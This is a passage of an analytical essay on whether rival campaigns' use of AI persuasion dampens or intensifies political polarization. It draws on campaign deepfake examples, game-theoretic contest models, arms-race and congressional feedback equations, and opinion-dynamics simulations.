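# When Opposing Political Sides Both Use AI Persuasion: Does It Dampen or Intensify Polarization?

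## The question, the two predictions and the ways to measure polarization

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or how they vote. It mostly relies on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can write messages and hold conversations. Campaigns have adopted them quickly. In a survey by the newsletter Anchor Change, 87 percent of campaign strategists used AI daily, according to The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times. Most research on AI persuasion tests one persuader on an audience that hears nothing from the other side. It is much less clear what happens to political polarization when rivals use the same tools. Their efforts might offset each other, or each side might push the other to send more and harsher messages.

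Opposing candidates both used AI videos in the 2026 Republican primary for a US Senate seat in Texas. In mid-January Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, posted an AI video of his opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic member of Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026), which reviewed five months of candidates' ads on Facebook and YouTube, noted the faceless figures in the background and a disclaimer at the end. Before the May runoff, Cornyn's campaign released an AI parody of the song "Love Shack" in which a man resembling Paxton rides in a car with two women labeled as his mistresses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad*. The order of the two videos does not prove that one provoked the other. Cornyn also used AI against other rivals, including a January depiction of a third candidate, Wesley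 Hunt, as a show dog.

Besides the videos that voters see, campaigns in both parties use AI to analyze voter data and write messages for narrow segments of the electorate, The Decoder reports. In a race where both campaigns use all of these tools, AI drafts each side's arguments, chooses who will receive them and produces the footage.

### Rhetoric, targeting and amplification

Persuasion with these tools involves three functions. Rhetoric is writing the message. Targeting is choosing who receives it, which campaigners call microtargeting when they fit the message to the traits of one person or a small group. Amplification is the extra reach a message gains from ranking systems, sharing or coordinated accounts.

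Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, write the effect of an ad as f × p, where p is the share of viewers whom the ad could move and f is the rate at which it moves them. Better rhetoric raises f, better targeting raises p, and amplification raises n, the number of times people see the message. If each additional viewing has roughly the same effect, as their data tentatively suggest, the total effect is n × f × p. Because the terms multiply, a campaign that improves each by a tenth increases its total effect by about a third.

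For most of the television era, campaigns worked mainly on n. They bought airtime by media market, a block of counties around a large city, and couldn't target anything smaller. In 2012 Barack Obama's campaign used large data sets to pick programs with more persuadable viewers and, by its internal estimate, became 14 percent more efficient than in 2008. Spenkuch and Toniatti call this a modest gain, about the size of the statistical uncertainty in their main result.

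AI changes the cost, speed and volume of political persuasion. In Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders report that Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group, claims to have used AI to cut the time it spent drafting fundraising appeals by a third in 2024, and that the Republican firm Push Digital Group uses AI to produce hundreds of variants of an ad automatically. AI may also change the quality of the rhetoric. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI beat expert human persuaders in written conversation. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect was much smaller but could still be detected, while the human persuaders' effect could not. However, the participants stayed through a conversation as part of a study, and voters outside a study can leave at any time.

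AI improves targeting partly by helping campaigns learn from voters. When canvassers from the Democratic group Swing Left talked to a voter in Pennsylvania's 10th Congressional District, an AI application combined his remarks with hundreds of similar conversations and passed the results to the campaign. Human staff could also read those notes, but not in time to change the next week's script.

Amplification is the function campaigns control least, because supporters do much of it. Schneier and Sanders point out that citizens use AI to express themselves and to spread their own side's message; about ten million Americans have used the chatbot Resistbot to help write and send messages to elected officials. AI makes drafting easier, so one committed supporter can do what once took a phone bank. But other people have no more time to read these messages, so the number seen may not rise as much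 as the number sent.

### Cancellation or spiral

On the cancellation view, equal tools offset each other. If one campaign finds a better argument for its tax plan, the other finds a better reply, and the voter ends up better informed but with about the same opinion as before. Research on ordinary advertising provides good evidence for this offsetting. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared neighboring counties in the same state during the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. The counties were alike, but their residents saw different numbers of ads because they happened to be in different media markets. When the average citizen saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, the gap in vote shares moved by about half a percentage point in that candidate's favor. The total number of ads had almost no effect on turnout.

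The claim that voters end up better informed is harder to support. A more persuasive argument isn't necessarily more accurate, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that persuasion depends on how many claims are made rather than whether they are true. If so, two well-equipped campaigns could leave a voter with twice as many false beliefs as one would, split evenly between the two sides.

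The spiral view starts from the same half point, which is worth having in a close election. Each campaign therefore has a reason to add messages whatever its opponent does. If both add the same number, neither gains, but neither can safely stop. Roughly constant returns make this worse, because the thousandth ad is worth about as much to its sponsor as the tenth, so each campaign has a reason to keep adding ads until its budget runs out. AI lowers the price of each additional message, so campaigns can send more before they reach that limit.

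On this view, the content also gets nastier. One example is the 2026 Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th district. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes an ad with deepfakes (AI-made footage of real people doing things they never did) of Representative Thomas Massie holding hands and checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen. Ads supporting Massie showed his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Donald Trump in a foxhole.

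In *Affect, Not Ideology* (2012), Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes thought the nature of campaigns a more plausible source of partisan dislike than disagreement over policy, since messages attacking the other party reinforce partisans' biased views of it. In *Deepening the rift* (2024), Martin and Nai found that, in multiparty elections, there was more mutual dislike between parties that adopt a negative tone. The dislike was higher among people whose own party attacks or is attacked, and the link was stronger for strong partisans. These are associations, and the causation could run the other way, because parties whose supporters already loathe each other have more to gain from attack ads.

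Some evidence against the spiral suggests that people do not recoil from opposing arguments. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three survey experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, and found no sign that contrary information hardens people's existing opinions, even under conditions that should have favored it. This is evidence against one kind of spiral, in which every message from the left pushes the right further right. Dislike could still drive a spiral, since a person can take in an opponent's argument about tariffs and still think worse of the opponent after a season of attack ads.

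### Three meanings of polarization

Part of the disagreement is about what "polarization" means. Researchers use at least three measures of it, and a two-sided contest could raise one while lowering another.

Even division means that public support for a policy is close to 50-50. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025), a formal model of political elites who can pay to shift public opinion, uses this measure. If p is the share of the public that supports a policy, polarization in this sense is the distance from consensus, ½ − |p − ½|. The variance, p(1 − p), ranks societies in the same order. Both are highest at p = ½ and fall to zero when everyone agrees. The opinion gap is the distance between the average positions of the two camps. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other camp's members, and Kunievsky notes that it can rise while opinions on policy stay the same.

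Suppose two hypothetical publics are considering the same policy. Each person rates the policy from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly for) and both camps from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the first public, half the people support the policy, views are mild, and the camps get on. In the second, 70 percent support it and views are just as mild, but the camps strongly dislike each other.

| | First public | Second public | Change |
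|---|---|---|---|
| Support and opposition | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% | |
| Even division, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.21 | falls |
| Average opinion in each camp | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | |
| Opinion gap | 20 | 20 | none |
| Rating of own camp and of the other | 65 and 55 | 80 and 15 | |
| Difference in warmth | 10 | 65 | rises |

By the first measure, the friendly public is more polarized, and in fact as polarized as a society can be, though most people would call it undecided and call the second public polarized. Both usages are reasonable, but a result about one does not automatically apply to the other. Kunievsky concludes that cheaper persuasion can either heighten or dampen polarization once two opposed elites alternate in power, where polarization means how close the public is to an even split. The model does not cover whether people in one half would let their children marry people in the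 other.

### The difference between the efforts and their sum

Who wins a contest depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, but polarization may depend on their combined effort. The cancellation view and the spiral view disagree mostly about whether it does.

Let a be the number of messages that a typical voter sees from one side and b the number from the other. In the simplest case, the effect on the margin of victory is k(a − b), where k is the effect of one extra message. In the county comparison, k is about 0.023 points per ad (half a point divided by 22). If each side adds 22 ads, the net effect, meaning what remains of both sides' persuasion after they offset each other, is zero, but the voter sees 44 more political ads. If each side adds 220, the net effect is still zero, but the voter sees 440 more.

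We can write the effect of all those messages on hostility as h(a + b). The cancellation view requires h to be zero, or negative if good arguments from both sides make people more respectful. The spiral view requires h to be positive and also requires escalation, meaning that a and b rise in response to each other. Escalation could be harmless, for example if two campaigns sent voters more and more dull, accurate leaflets. There could also be a positive h without escalation, if AI makes messages cheap and each side would send more of them regardless of what the other does. Evidence that h is positive is therefore not evidence of escalation, and vice versa.

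Spenkuch and Toniatti give a value for k but not for h. They tested whether total advertising changed turnout, and turnout can stay flat even if voters become angrier. Their evidence also suggests that much of the shift in vote shares came from changes in which partisans turned out, and less of it from changed minds. The offsetting they document is therefore in votes, and only partly in opinions.

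With targeting, two campaigns' effects can cancel in the average while individual voters still move. Take the first public above, with camps at 60 and 40, and suppose that each campaign sends its messages only to its own supporters and moves them two points outward. The camps now stand at 62 and 38. The average opinion is still 50 and the split is still even, so a poll that measured only the overall balance would show no change, but the opinion gap has grown from 20 to 24 points. Equal tools can leave each voter in place only if the two sides' messages reach the same people. Good targeting tends to separate the audiences, at least when a campaign aims to rouse its base. Campaigns that aim at undecided voters will often pick the same people, so their effects are more likely to offset each other.

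### Access and use

All of this assumes that both sides use the AI tools available to them. Symmetric access means that both can obtain tools of similar quality and cost, but they may not use them equally. In the Texas race, Cornyn and Paxton both used AI video in the primary. Paxton won and went on to face the Democrat James Talarico, and his campaign ran an AI ad that showed Talarico defacing a Bible with crayon. Talarico said in CBS News' *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"* (2026) that he would not use AI in his political advertising and that human beings made every ad his campaign put out.

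The imbalance in video was national. Republicans accounted for most of the 220 AI-generated ads the Wesleyan Media Project had counted by October 11, according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). Differences in what each side's supporters will tolerate explain the imbalance better than a lack of money for tools. Schneier on Security reports that Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund with a significant focus on AI, has invested $50 million since 2017, while the Republican-aligned Startup Caucus had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022. But Democratic voters are more skeptical of AI than Republican voters, progressive groups report angry emails about it, and the National Democratic Training Committee rejects AI videos of opponents outright. The two parties look much more alike in how they use AI behind the scenes, for drafting and data work.

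Campaigns may also have a tactical reason not to use AI persuasion. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to react to a description of campaign contact, which varied whether a human or a chatbot would make it and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people judged the chatbot version less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their autonomy. They also trusted the organization behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaign contact in future. Openly persuasive contact drew similar negative reactions. The description disclosed the use of AI, so the reaction may be weaker when people don't know that a machine wrote the message. Where disclosure is the rule, though, a campaign that answers its rival's chatbot with its own loses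 some public trust and acceptance, regardless of how many votes the chatbot wins.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that when both sides rely on the most capable systems, the companies that build and control those systems gain leverage over the contest. If two campaigns use the same supplier, they have equal access only as long as the supplier treats them equally.

### The kinds of evidence

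Strategic models can show what two campaigns would do if each cared only about winning, and in particular whether cheaper tools would increase the effort on both sides. Models of opinion change treat the messages as fixed, and researchers use them to calculate where public opinion settles when people hear from both sides. Simulations in which language models play the campaigns and the voters can run thousands more exchanges than anyone could stage with people, but we don't know how closely the artificial voters resemble real ones. Experiments with people measure real changes in opinions and feelings, usually over one session and with a single persuader. Studies of social media feeds can show whether hostile posts spread further than civil ones, and whether the people who write them learn from that. Only in elections do real campaigns respond to each other with all their resources, but no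 one can rerun the Texas primary without AI to see what difference it made.

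## Strategic models of two competing persuaders

In a strategic model, each campaign has a goal and a set of choices. The analyst looks for an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Most of the models below predate language models. Economists and mathematicians developed them to study lobbying, arms races and advertising, and AI is represented as a change in one number, usually the cost of a message or the strength of a reply.

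### The Tullock contest

In a Tullock contest, rivals spend effort on a prize that only one of them can win, and nobody gets the effort back. The economist Gordon Tullock described the best-known version in 1980. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) mentions war, research races and the labor market as examples. The side that makes more effort is more likely to win but can still lose, so the model suits elections.

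Suppose two campaigns choose their numbers of messages, x1 and x2, at the same time. Winning is worth V to each of them, and a message costs c. Campaign 1 wins with probability x1/(x1 + x2), so its expected profit is

V·x1/(x1 + x2) − c·x1

One more message raises its chance of winning by x2/(x1 + x2)², and it keeps adding messages until V times that amount has fallen to c. Campaign 2 faces the same problem, so both send the same number x. The condition V·x/(2x)² = c then gives

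x = V/(4c)

With V = 100 and c = 1, each campaign sends 25 messages, spends 25, wins half the time and expects a profit of 25. If AI cuts the cost of a message to 0.1 for both, each sends 250 messages. Each still spends 25 and wins half the time, but voters get 500 messages instead of 50.

Only the lower cost increases the number of messages. If better rhetoric made every message on both sides three times as persuasive, the threes would cancel in x1/(x1 + x2), and each campaign would still send 25. The model therefore supports the cancellation view when AI improves message quality, but predicts many more messages when AI cuts their cost.

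If only one campaign has the cheaper tools, the total number of messages grows much less. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) shows that the two sides in this kind of contest spend the same amount of money even when their costs differ, so a side whose messages cost a tenth as much sends ten times as many. In the example, it sends about 83 messages to its rival's 8, for a total of 91, and wins ten times out of eleven. The first campaign to adopt AI therefore adds about 41 messages to the total, and the second adds about 409. The second campaign has a strong motive to adopt AI because doing so raises its expected profit from below 1 to 25. Talarico's refusal to use AI in his ads doesn't fit this reasoning, since the model leaves out supporters who would punish a campaign for using it.

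A third candidate without AI tools may quit the race. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that a contestant in a three-way race drops out when its cost per message, divided by the value it puts on winning, exceeds the sum of the same ratio for the other two. Suppose all three value winning equally. If each pays 1 per message, all stay in, but if AI cuts the two large campaigns' cost to 0.1 each, the small one drops out because its cost of 1 exceeds their combined 0.2.

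Both large campaigns would be better off if they could agree to send less. Suppose, at the old cost of 1, that each can hold back and send 5 messages or go all out and send 25. One campaign's expected profit is then:

| | Rival sends 5 | Rival sends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign sends 5 | 45 | 12 |
| Campaign sends 25 | 58 | 25 |

Whatever the rival does, a campaign earns more by sending 25 messages than by sending 5, so both send 25 and earn 25 each, when they could have earned 45 each by both sending 5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At the AI price, the profits in the table stay the same, but the choice is between 50 and 250 messages. The campaigns are no worse off than before, but voters receive ten times as many messages. This result applies to a single contest. Campaigns that compete repeatedly or can enforce an agreement have other options.

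The campaigns escalate surprisingly little in this model. Campaign 1's best reply to x2 messages is √(V·x2/c) − x2. If they start with few messages, both increase their output for a few rounds, with 5 messages drawing a reply of 17 and 17 drawing a reply of 24, before they settle at 25 each. If the rival sends 50, the best reply falls to about 21 because matching it would be too expensive. The large number of messages at the AI price comes from the low cost of each message to its sender, and a campaign would send about as many even if it ignored small changes in the other's output.

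The tenfold figure depends on every message costing the same. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) includes a version of the contest in which effort grows only with the square root of V/c, and there a tenfold cut in cost would roughly triple the messages. The ratio x1/(x1 + x2) is also a guess about voters. It makes 44 ads against 22 as useful as 440 against 220, whereas the county data of Spenkuch and Toniatti suggest that the absolute difference in ads matters. If so, campaigns would spend up to their budgets, and a tenfold cut in cost would again buy ten times as many messages.

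I find a different objection more serious. The most natural reason to believe in the ratio is that attention is scarce. If a voter looks at twenty political messages a week, drawn at random from everything sent, then a campaign's share of her attention is x1/(x1 + x2). After AI arrives, she still looks at twenty messages, and the other 480 go unread. The model then predicts that campaigns will send far more messages without changing what voters see.

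### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist, wrote a pair of equations for nations that arm because their neighbors do. Escalation, which hardly matters in the Tullock contest, is the whole subject here. Let x and y be the volume or harshness of each side's messages:

dx/dt = a·y − m·x + g

dy/dt = b·x − n·y + g

In these equations a and b are reaction rates, which measure how strongly each side responds to the other. The restraint rates m and n cover cost, fatigue and embarrassment, and g is a constant push that would keep each side campaigning even against a silent opponent. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the level at which x settles:

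x = g·(a + n)/(mn − ab)

This makes sense only if mn exceeds ab. Otherwise both sides keep increasing their attacks. One extra attack provokes b/n attacks in return, and each of those provokes a/m more, so every full round multiplies the original by ab/(mn). If that ratio is below 1, each round adds fewer attacks than the last, and the additions shrink toward zero.

With m = n = 1 and g = 1, each side settles at a volume of 2 if both reaction rates are 0.5. If both rates are 0.9, each side settles at 10, so a rate less than twice as high produces five times the volume. At 1.1, the volumes never settle. Whether they settle depends only on the product of the two rates, so a side that reacts weakly can hold back one that reacts strongly. With a = 1.1 and b = 0.5, the side with the higher rate settles at about 4.7 and its rival at about 3.3.

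AI could plausibly raise the reaction rates, since a campaign can answer an attack the same afternoon, and lower the restraint rates, since the answer costs little. Both changes move the contest toward the runaway region, but runaway escalation would be hard to detect in a single election. Starting from zero, a contest with reaction rates of 0.9 reaches 1.8 after two units of time, and one with rates of 1.1 reaches 2.2. If the unit is a month, an observer would have trouble telling them apart in the first half of a campaign. The levels are 6.3 and 17 after ten months, when the election may already be over.

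The main weakness of Richardson's equations is that the rivals react mechanically. They have no goal, budget or election day, and they don't look ahead, so they would follow even a ruinous spiral. The equations describe a spiral once we know the reaction rates, but they don't explain why a campaign would have those rates.

### Feedback in the US Congress

A close relative of Richardson's equations has met real data. Leonard, Lipsitz and colleagues (2021), in *The nonlinear feedback dynamics of asymmetric political polarization*, modeled the ideological positions of the two parties in the US Congress, with the center at zero, conservatives above it and liberals below. For Republicans the equation is

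τ·dx_r/dt = tanh(α·x_r − γ·x_d) − x_r + b_r

where x_r and x_d are the two parties' positions, τ sets the pace, and b_r is a slight conservative bias. The term −x_r pulls the party back to the center. Two kinds of feedback push it out. Self-reinforcement, α, means that a party's extremity breeds more extremity, for instance when its leaders back primary challengers against moderates. Reflexive partisanship, γ, means that a party opposes something because the other party supports it, which is Richardson's reaction rate under another name. The function tanh keeps the feedback between −1 and 1, so runaway parties come to rest far from the center instead of diverging forever.

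When only one kind of feedback operates and is equally strong in both parties, the threshold is 1. Leonard and colleagues started the parties at 0.3 and −0.3. With feedback of 0.9, the parties moved back almost to the center, and with 1.1 they moved far apart. When both kinds operate, the threshold is (1 − α_r)(1 − α_d) = γ_r·γ_d. This has the same form as Richardson's mn = ab, where 1 − α is the restraint left after subtracting a party's own momentum.

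To find out which feedback better explains the record, they fed the model an annual index of how liberal or conservative the public's mood was, ran 4,000 simulations for each explanation, and compared the results with positions estimated from roll-call votes between 1979 and 2019. Self-reinforcement fit best. Compared with its lowest error, the lowest error was about a fifth higher under reflexive partisanship and more than twice as high without any feedback.

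The difference in how well the models reproduce asymmetry between the parties is more informative. Republicans moved further from the center than Democrats did, and the best run with self-reinforcement reproduced 80 percent of that gap by 2019, compared with 57 percent for the best run with reflexive partisanship. Mutual reaction has trouble producing such a gap because whichever party moves first causes the other to move too.

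The parties in Congress therefore seem to have drifted apart more through self-reinforcement within each party than by provoking each other. If the same holds for AI campaigning, tools for rousing a party's own base, raising money from it and punishing the party's moderates may matter more than rapid replies to the other side. Two campaigns could then both polarize without responding much to each other. Leonard and colleagues also found that a modest norm of bipartisanship (a small negative γ in both parties) would not have prevented the rise in polarization.

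However, they studied how legislators vote, which is different from persuasive messages such as attack ads. Their data also begin after a bipartisan period, and polarization mostly rises from there. Over the longer history of Congress, the parties' opinions have moved in waves, as *An affinity-based opinion dynamics model for the evolving pattern of political polarization* points out in criticizing a different model. A theory of runaway feedback has to explain how earlier waves subsided.

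### Who goes negative

We can infer little about the tone of messages from their volume. In *Modeling Negative Campaigning* (1995), Skaperdas and Grofman let candidates use their resources for positive or negative campaigning. Positive campaigning wins over undecided voters. Negative campaigning makes some of the opponent's supporters undecided, but also loses the attacker some of its own supporters.

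In a two-candidate race, the front-runner campaigns more positively and the trailing candidate attacks more. The front-runner has more supporters, so an attack on the front-runner can sway more people. In a three-candidate race, no candidate attacks the weaker of their two opponents, and a candidate far behind the others stays positive. On this account, tone depends on the candidates' standing in the polls, not on who attacked first. If AI makes every kind of message cheaper for both sides, the trailing candidate should still attack more.

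The Texas primary did not fit the three-candidate result well. Cornyn's campaign used AI to depict Wesley Hunt, who later missed the runoff, as a show dog. The election rules may explain the mismatch. Skaperdas and Grofman assumed that the candidate with the most votes wins outright, but in Texas a third-placed candidate could still threaten a rival's place in the runoff.

In *Negative Campaigning in a Probabilistic Voting Model* (2013), Brueckner and Lee found that the more centrist candidate attacks more. Their model assumes that positive spending makes a candidate look more moderate and negative spending makes the opponent look more extreme. The centrist has little to gain from looking even more moderate, but the farther her opponent already seems from the center, the more votes the opponent loses by seeming more extreme still. Skaperdas and Grofman's model therefore predicts that a centrist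 front-runner will be the more positive candidate, while Brueckner and Lee's predicts that she will be the more negative one. The empirical studies that Brueckner and Lee surveyed had not tested whether more centrist candidates attack more.

In Brueckner and Lee's model, candidates attack more when negative spending becomes more potent relative to positive spending. This relative potency is the model's most useful quantity for understanding AI's effects. If deepfakes improve attack ads more than they improve ads about a candidate's own biography, both campaigns will turn nastier at the same time, which could easily look like retaliation.

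### When rivalry informs the audience

All of these models treat a message as something that pushes voters' opinions. Messages can also inform voters, and part of the case for the cancellation view is that two well-equipped rivals leave the public better informed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, worked out when this happens. In their model, each persuader chooses a test, such as a clinical trial or a commissioned report, and the audience sees the result. The persuader can pick a test that suits its case but can't fake or hide the result. Tests are free, all persuaders choose at the same time, and the audience updates its beliefs by the rules of probability.

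They compared rivals with colluders, who choose their tests together to maximize their joint payoff. Collusion can't reveal more than competition, whatever the persuaders want, if and only if the setting is "Blackwell-connected", meaning that each persuader, whatever the others reveal, can alone produce any more informative outcome that the whole group could.

The proof in one direction is by contradiction. Suppose the colluders' outcome were more informative than the rivals' equilibrium. At least one persuader must prefer it, or the colluders wouldn't have chosen it. But that persuader could have produced it alone, so the rivals weren't in equilibrium.

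In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example of failure, two drug companies can each test only their own drug. Each drug has a 20 percent chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25 percent of patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34 percent. If only one reveals, it sells to 20 percent and its rival sells to 40 percent, so both stay silent. The dilemma is the same as in the Tullock contest, with silence in place of noise. If each company could also test the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

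Because candidates can usually investigate each other, negative campaigning can inform voters. In a model by Polborn and Yi that Brueckner and Lee describe, voters learn unfavorable facts about a candidate only through the opponent's attacks. If both campaigns talked only about themselves, voters might not learn those facts.

Political rivals also tend to want exactly opposite things, which helps the audience. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, found that when one persuader's gain is the other's loss, the audience typically learns the full truth in every equilibrium.

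Suppose a voter will support a bill if she thinks it at least 50 percent likely to work, and she starts at 30 percent. A lone lobbyist for the bill could commission a report that always endorses a good bill and endorses a bad one three times in seven. Each endorsement would raise her estimate to exactly 50 percent, so she would support the bill 60 percent of the time. An opposing lobbyist could commission a fully accurate report, which would limit her support to the 30 percent of cases in which the bill works. The bill's lobbyist can guarantee the same 30 percent with an accurate report of its own, so neither side can expect to do better by slanting its report.

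Some laboratory evidence supports this. In an experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared one persuader with two who revealed information in turn. The two together revealed more than the lone persuader, and the one who went first relied less on deliberately noisy evidence.

How far these results apply to an AI campaign depends on whether their assumptions hold. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can drown out other people's information with useless messages, but a Tullock contest at a tenth of the old cost looks very much like that. They also assume that results are public, while a targeted message may reach only people who will never see the reply. Deepfakes violate the assumption that results can't be faked. It also matters whether the rivals have matching abilities. Ravindran and Cui show that competition can reduce what the audience learns when the rivals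 have only a very limited range of tests.

Competition can push even honest rivals to publish too fast. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two news outlets that can each publish a fast report or a thorough one. Thorough reporting takes time, and the length of the delay reveals how good an outlet's reporters are. Revealing this loses the outlet customers on average. If the outlets care about accuracy, but not very much, their payoffs might be 3.5 each when both are thorough and 2.5 each when both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each outlet does better by being fast whatever the other does, so both publish fast and get 2.5 instead of 3.5. Campaigns that use AI to answer an accusation within the hour are in a similar position, since a campaign that stops to check its facts leaves the accusation unanswered in the meantime.

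If the conditions hold, the opinion gap should narrow on questions of fact, because people who start with the same beliefs and see the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Disagreements about values would remain. The model doesn't cover how the two sides feel about each other.

### Elites who alternate in power

Kunievsky is the only author here who wrote with AI persuasion in mind. The model concerns governing elites who need majority support for their policies, and it begins with a single elite. In each period, chance determines which of two policies the elite wants, and getting that policy is worth H. The elite needs the support of at least half the public; at exactly half, it can enact either policy. It can move public support from p to p′ at a cost that rises faster than the distance. The examples below use a cost of k·(p′ − p)², so a lower k lowers the cost of persuasion.

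A single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it toward an even split. Suppose k = 25, H = 1, and the elite values the next period at 0.9 of the present one (its patience). It currently wants policy 1, which has 60 percent support, and is equally likely to want either policy next period. Doing nothing now has a total value of 1.79, but the elite would have to lower support by ten points if it wanted policy 0 next period. Reducing support to about 57 percent now has a slightly higher value, 1.82, because a later switch would then take less persuasion. When persuasion takes fewer resources, the elite moves opinion toward an even split faster.

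The calculation changes when two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. If support is near 50 percent when the rival takes over, the rival can tip it at little cost, so the insurance of an even split now helps the opponent. The elite in power may prefer what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", a majority just large enough that the rival won't pay to overturn it. The rival will spend at most H, so it would shift support by at most √(H/k), and the smallest safe majority for policy 1 is that far above 50 percent.

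With the same numbers and one turn for each elite, the longest worthwhile shift at k = 25 is 0.2, so the rival would overturn support of 0.6 but not 0.7. If the first mover stays at 0.6, it gets 1 now and nothing later, because the rival will get whichever policy it wants. Moving to 0.7 lowers the first mover's payoff by 25 × 0.1² = 0.25 but keeps policy 1 in place for the next period. The first mover has an even chance of still wanting that policy, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 today. Its total payoff from moving is therefore 1 − 0.25 + 0.45 = 1.20, compared with 1 from staying.

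Kunievsky's formulas give these results for other costs:

| k | Safe majority | Value of moving there | Value of staying at 0.6 | Support after the rival's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | already there | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 or 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.60 or 0.50 |
| 2 | none | none | 1.00 | 0.60 or 0.50 |

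At k = 10 and k = 4, a safe majority exists but costs too much to build, so the first mover keeps support at 0.6. The rival wants policy 0 half the time, and when it does, it pulls support back to 0.5. Below k = 4, no majority is safe because the rival could overturn even unanimous support.

The table helps reconcile two of Kunievsky's results, which apply to different ranges of k. In the two-period analysis, lower costs lead the first mover to choose less polarization where locking in is worthwhile. In the long-horizon analysis, low costs lead to maximal polarization. As k falls from 100 to about 11, the safe majority grows, and the first mover raises support from 60 percent to about 80 to match it. At that point locking in stops being worthwhile, so the first mover leaves support within the rival's reach. As persuasion gets cheaper, the public therefore becomes less evenly divided at first,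 then rather abruptly more evenly divided.

The long-horizon results come from computations over 600 periods. In these, once persuasion is cheap, neither elite can deter the other, and each does best with a public it can swing at little cost. The switch near k = 11 occurs in the two-period example, and in the longer game k = 10 is still fairly expensive. With this cost formula, only the ratio of H to k matters, so doubling the stakes has the same effect as halving the cost of persuasion. Kunievsky doesn't estimate H or k from data, so we can't say on which side of the switch an AI-equipped democracy would fall.

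Kunievsky finds that rivalry can dampen polarization, but polarization here means an even division of opinion, so the finding doesn't show how rivalry affects hostility. An elite could build a safe majority of 70 percent with messages that teach people to despise the other 30 percent.

The model also differs considerably from an election campaign. Only the elite in power persuades anyone, so the two sides never speak at the same time. They alternate in office on a fixed schedule regardless of public opinion, so neither side persuades people in order to win elections, which is the main reason real campaigns do it. The ruling elite also gets exactly the shift in opinion it pays for, because the model leaves out people who ignore a message or react against it.

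## Models of how opinions respond to messages from both sides

Researchers use agent-based models to study how opinions change when people can ignore a message or shift their opinions away from it. These models are computer simulations of many individuals who influence each other according to simple rules.

Each simulated person, or agent, usually has an opinion between 0 and 1. On a proposed tax, 0 might mean firmly against and 1 firmly for. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random and uses the model's rule to adjust one agent's opinion in response to the other's. After thousands or millions of these contacts, the opinions may have merged into one cluster, split into two camps or stayed scattered. Any camps result from the rule and the starting opinions, since the programmer doesn't specify them in advance.

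Models of opinion in the 1950s and 1960s usually assumed that people who talk move part of the way toward each other's view. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) explains that this always ends in complete agreement unless some groups have no contact with the rest, even indirectly. Two people with different views don't have to meet, because the people between them pass the influence along. Most societies haven't reached agreement, and in 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked what a modeler would have to assume to get two opposed camps.

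### Ignoring distant views

Bounded-confidence models assume that people are influenced only by views close to their own. In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, Hegselmann and Krause (2002) simulated 625 agents who started with random opinions. Each agent adopted the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of its own. When that distance was 0.01, 38 different opinions remained. With a limit of 0.15 the agents formed two camps, and with a limit of 0.25 they all agreed.

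The camps form because agents at the ends of the scale have neighbors on only one side, so they move inward. Opinions cluster just inside the ends, and these clusters attract agents from the sparser areas around them. Eventually the gap in the middle becomes too wide for agents on opposite sides to influence each other, and the camps stay separate. This process doesn't require hostility, and it can't make anyone more extreme than the most extreme agents were at the start.

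Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, added two media sources with equal and opposite views, so their model fairly closely resembles two equally equipped campaigns. In one contact out of ten, an agent hears a source instead of another agent and moves halfway toward it. Agents mostly hear the source nearer to their own view, but either source can reach any agent, and neither pushes an agent's opinion further from its own. Opinions range from −1 to 1. With the sources at −0.5 and 0.5, the agents formed two camps if they ignored other agents whose opinions were more than about 0.5 from their own, and a single cluster if they also listened to agents further away than that.

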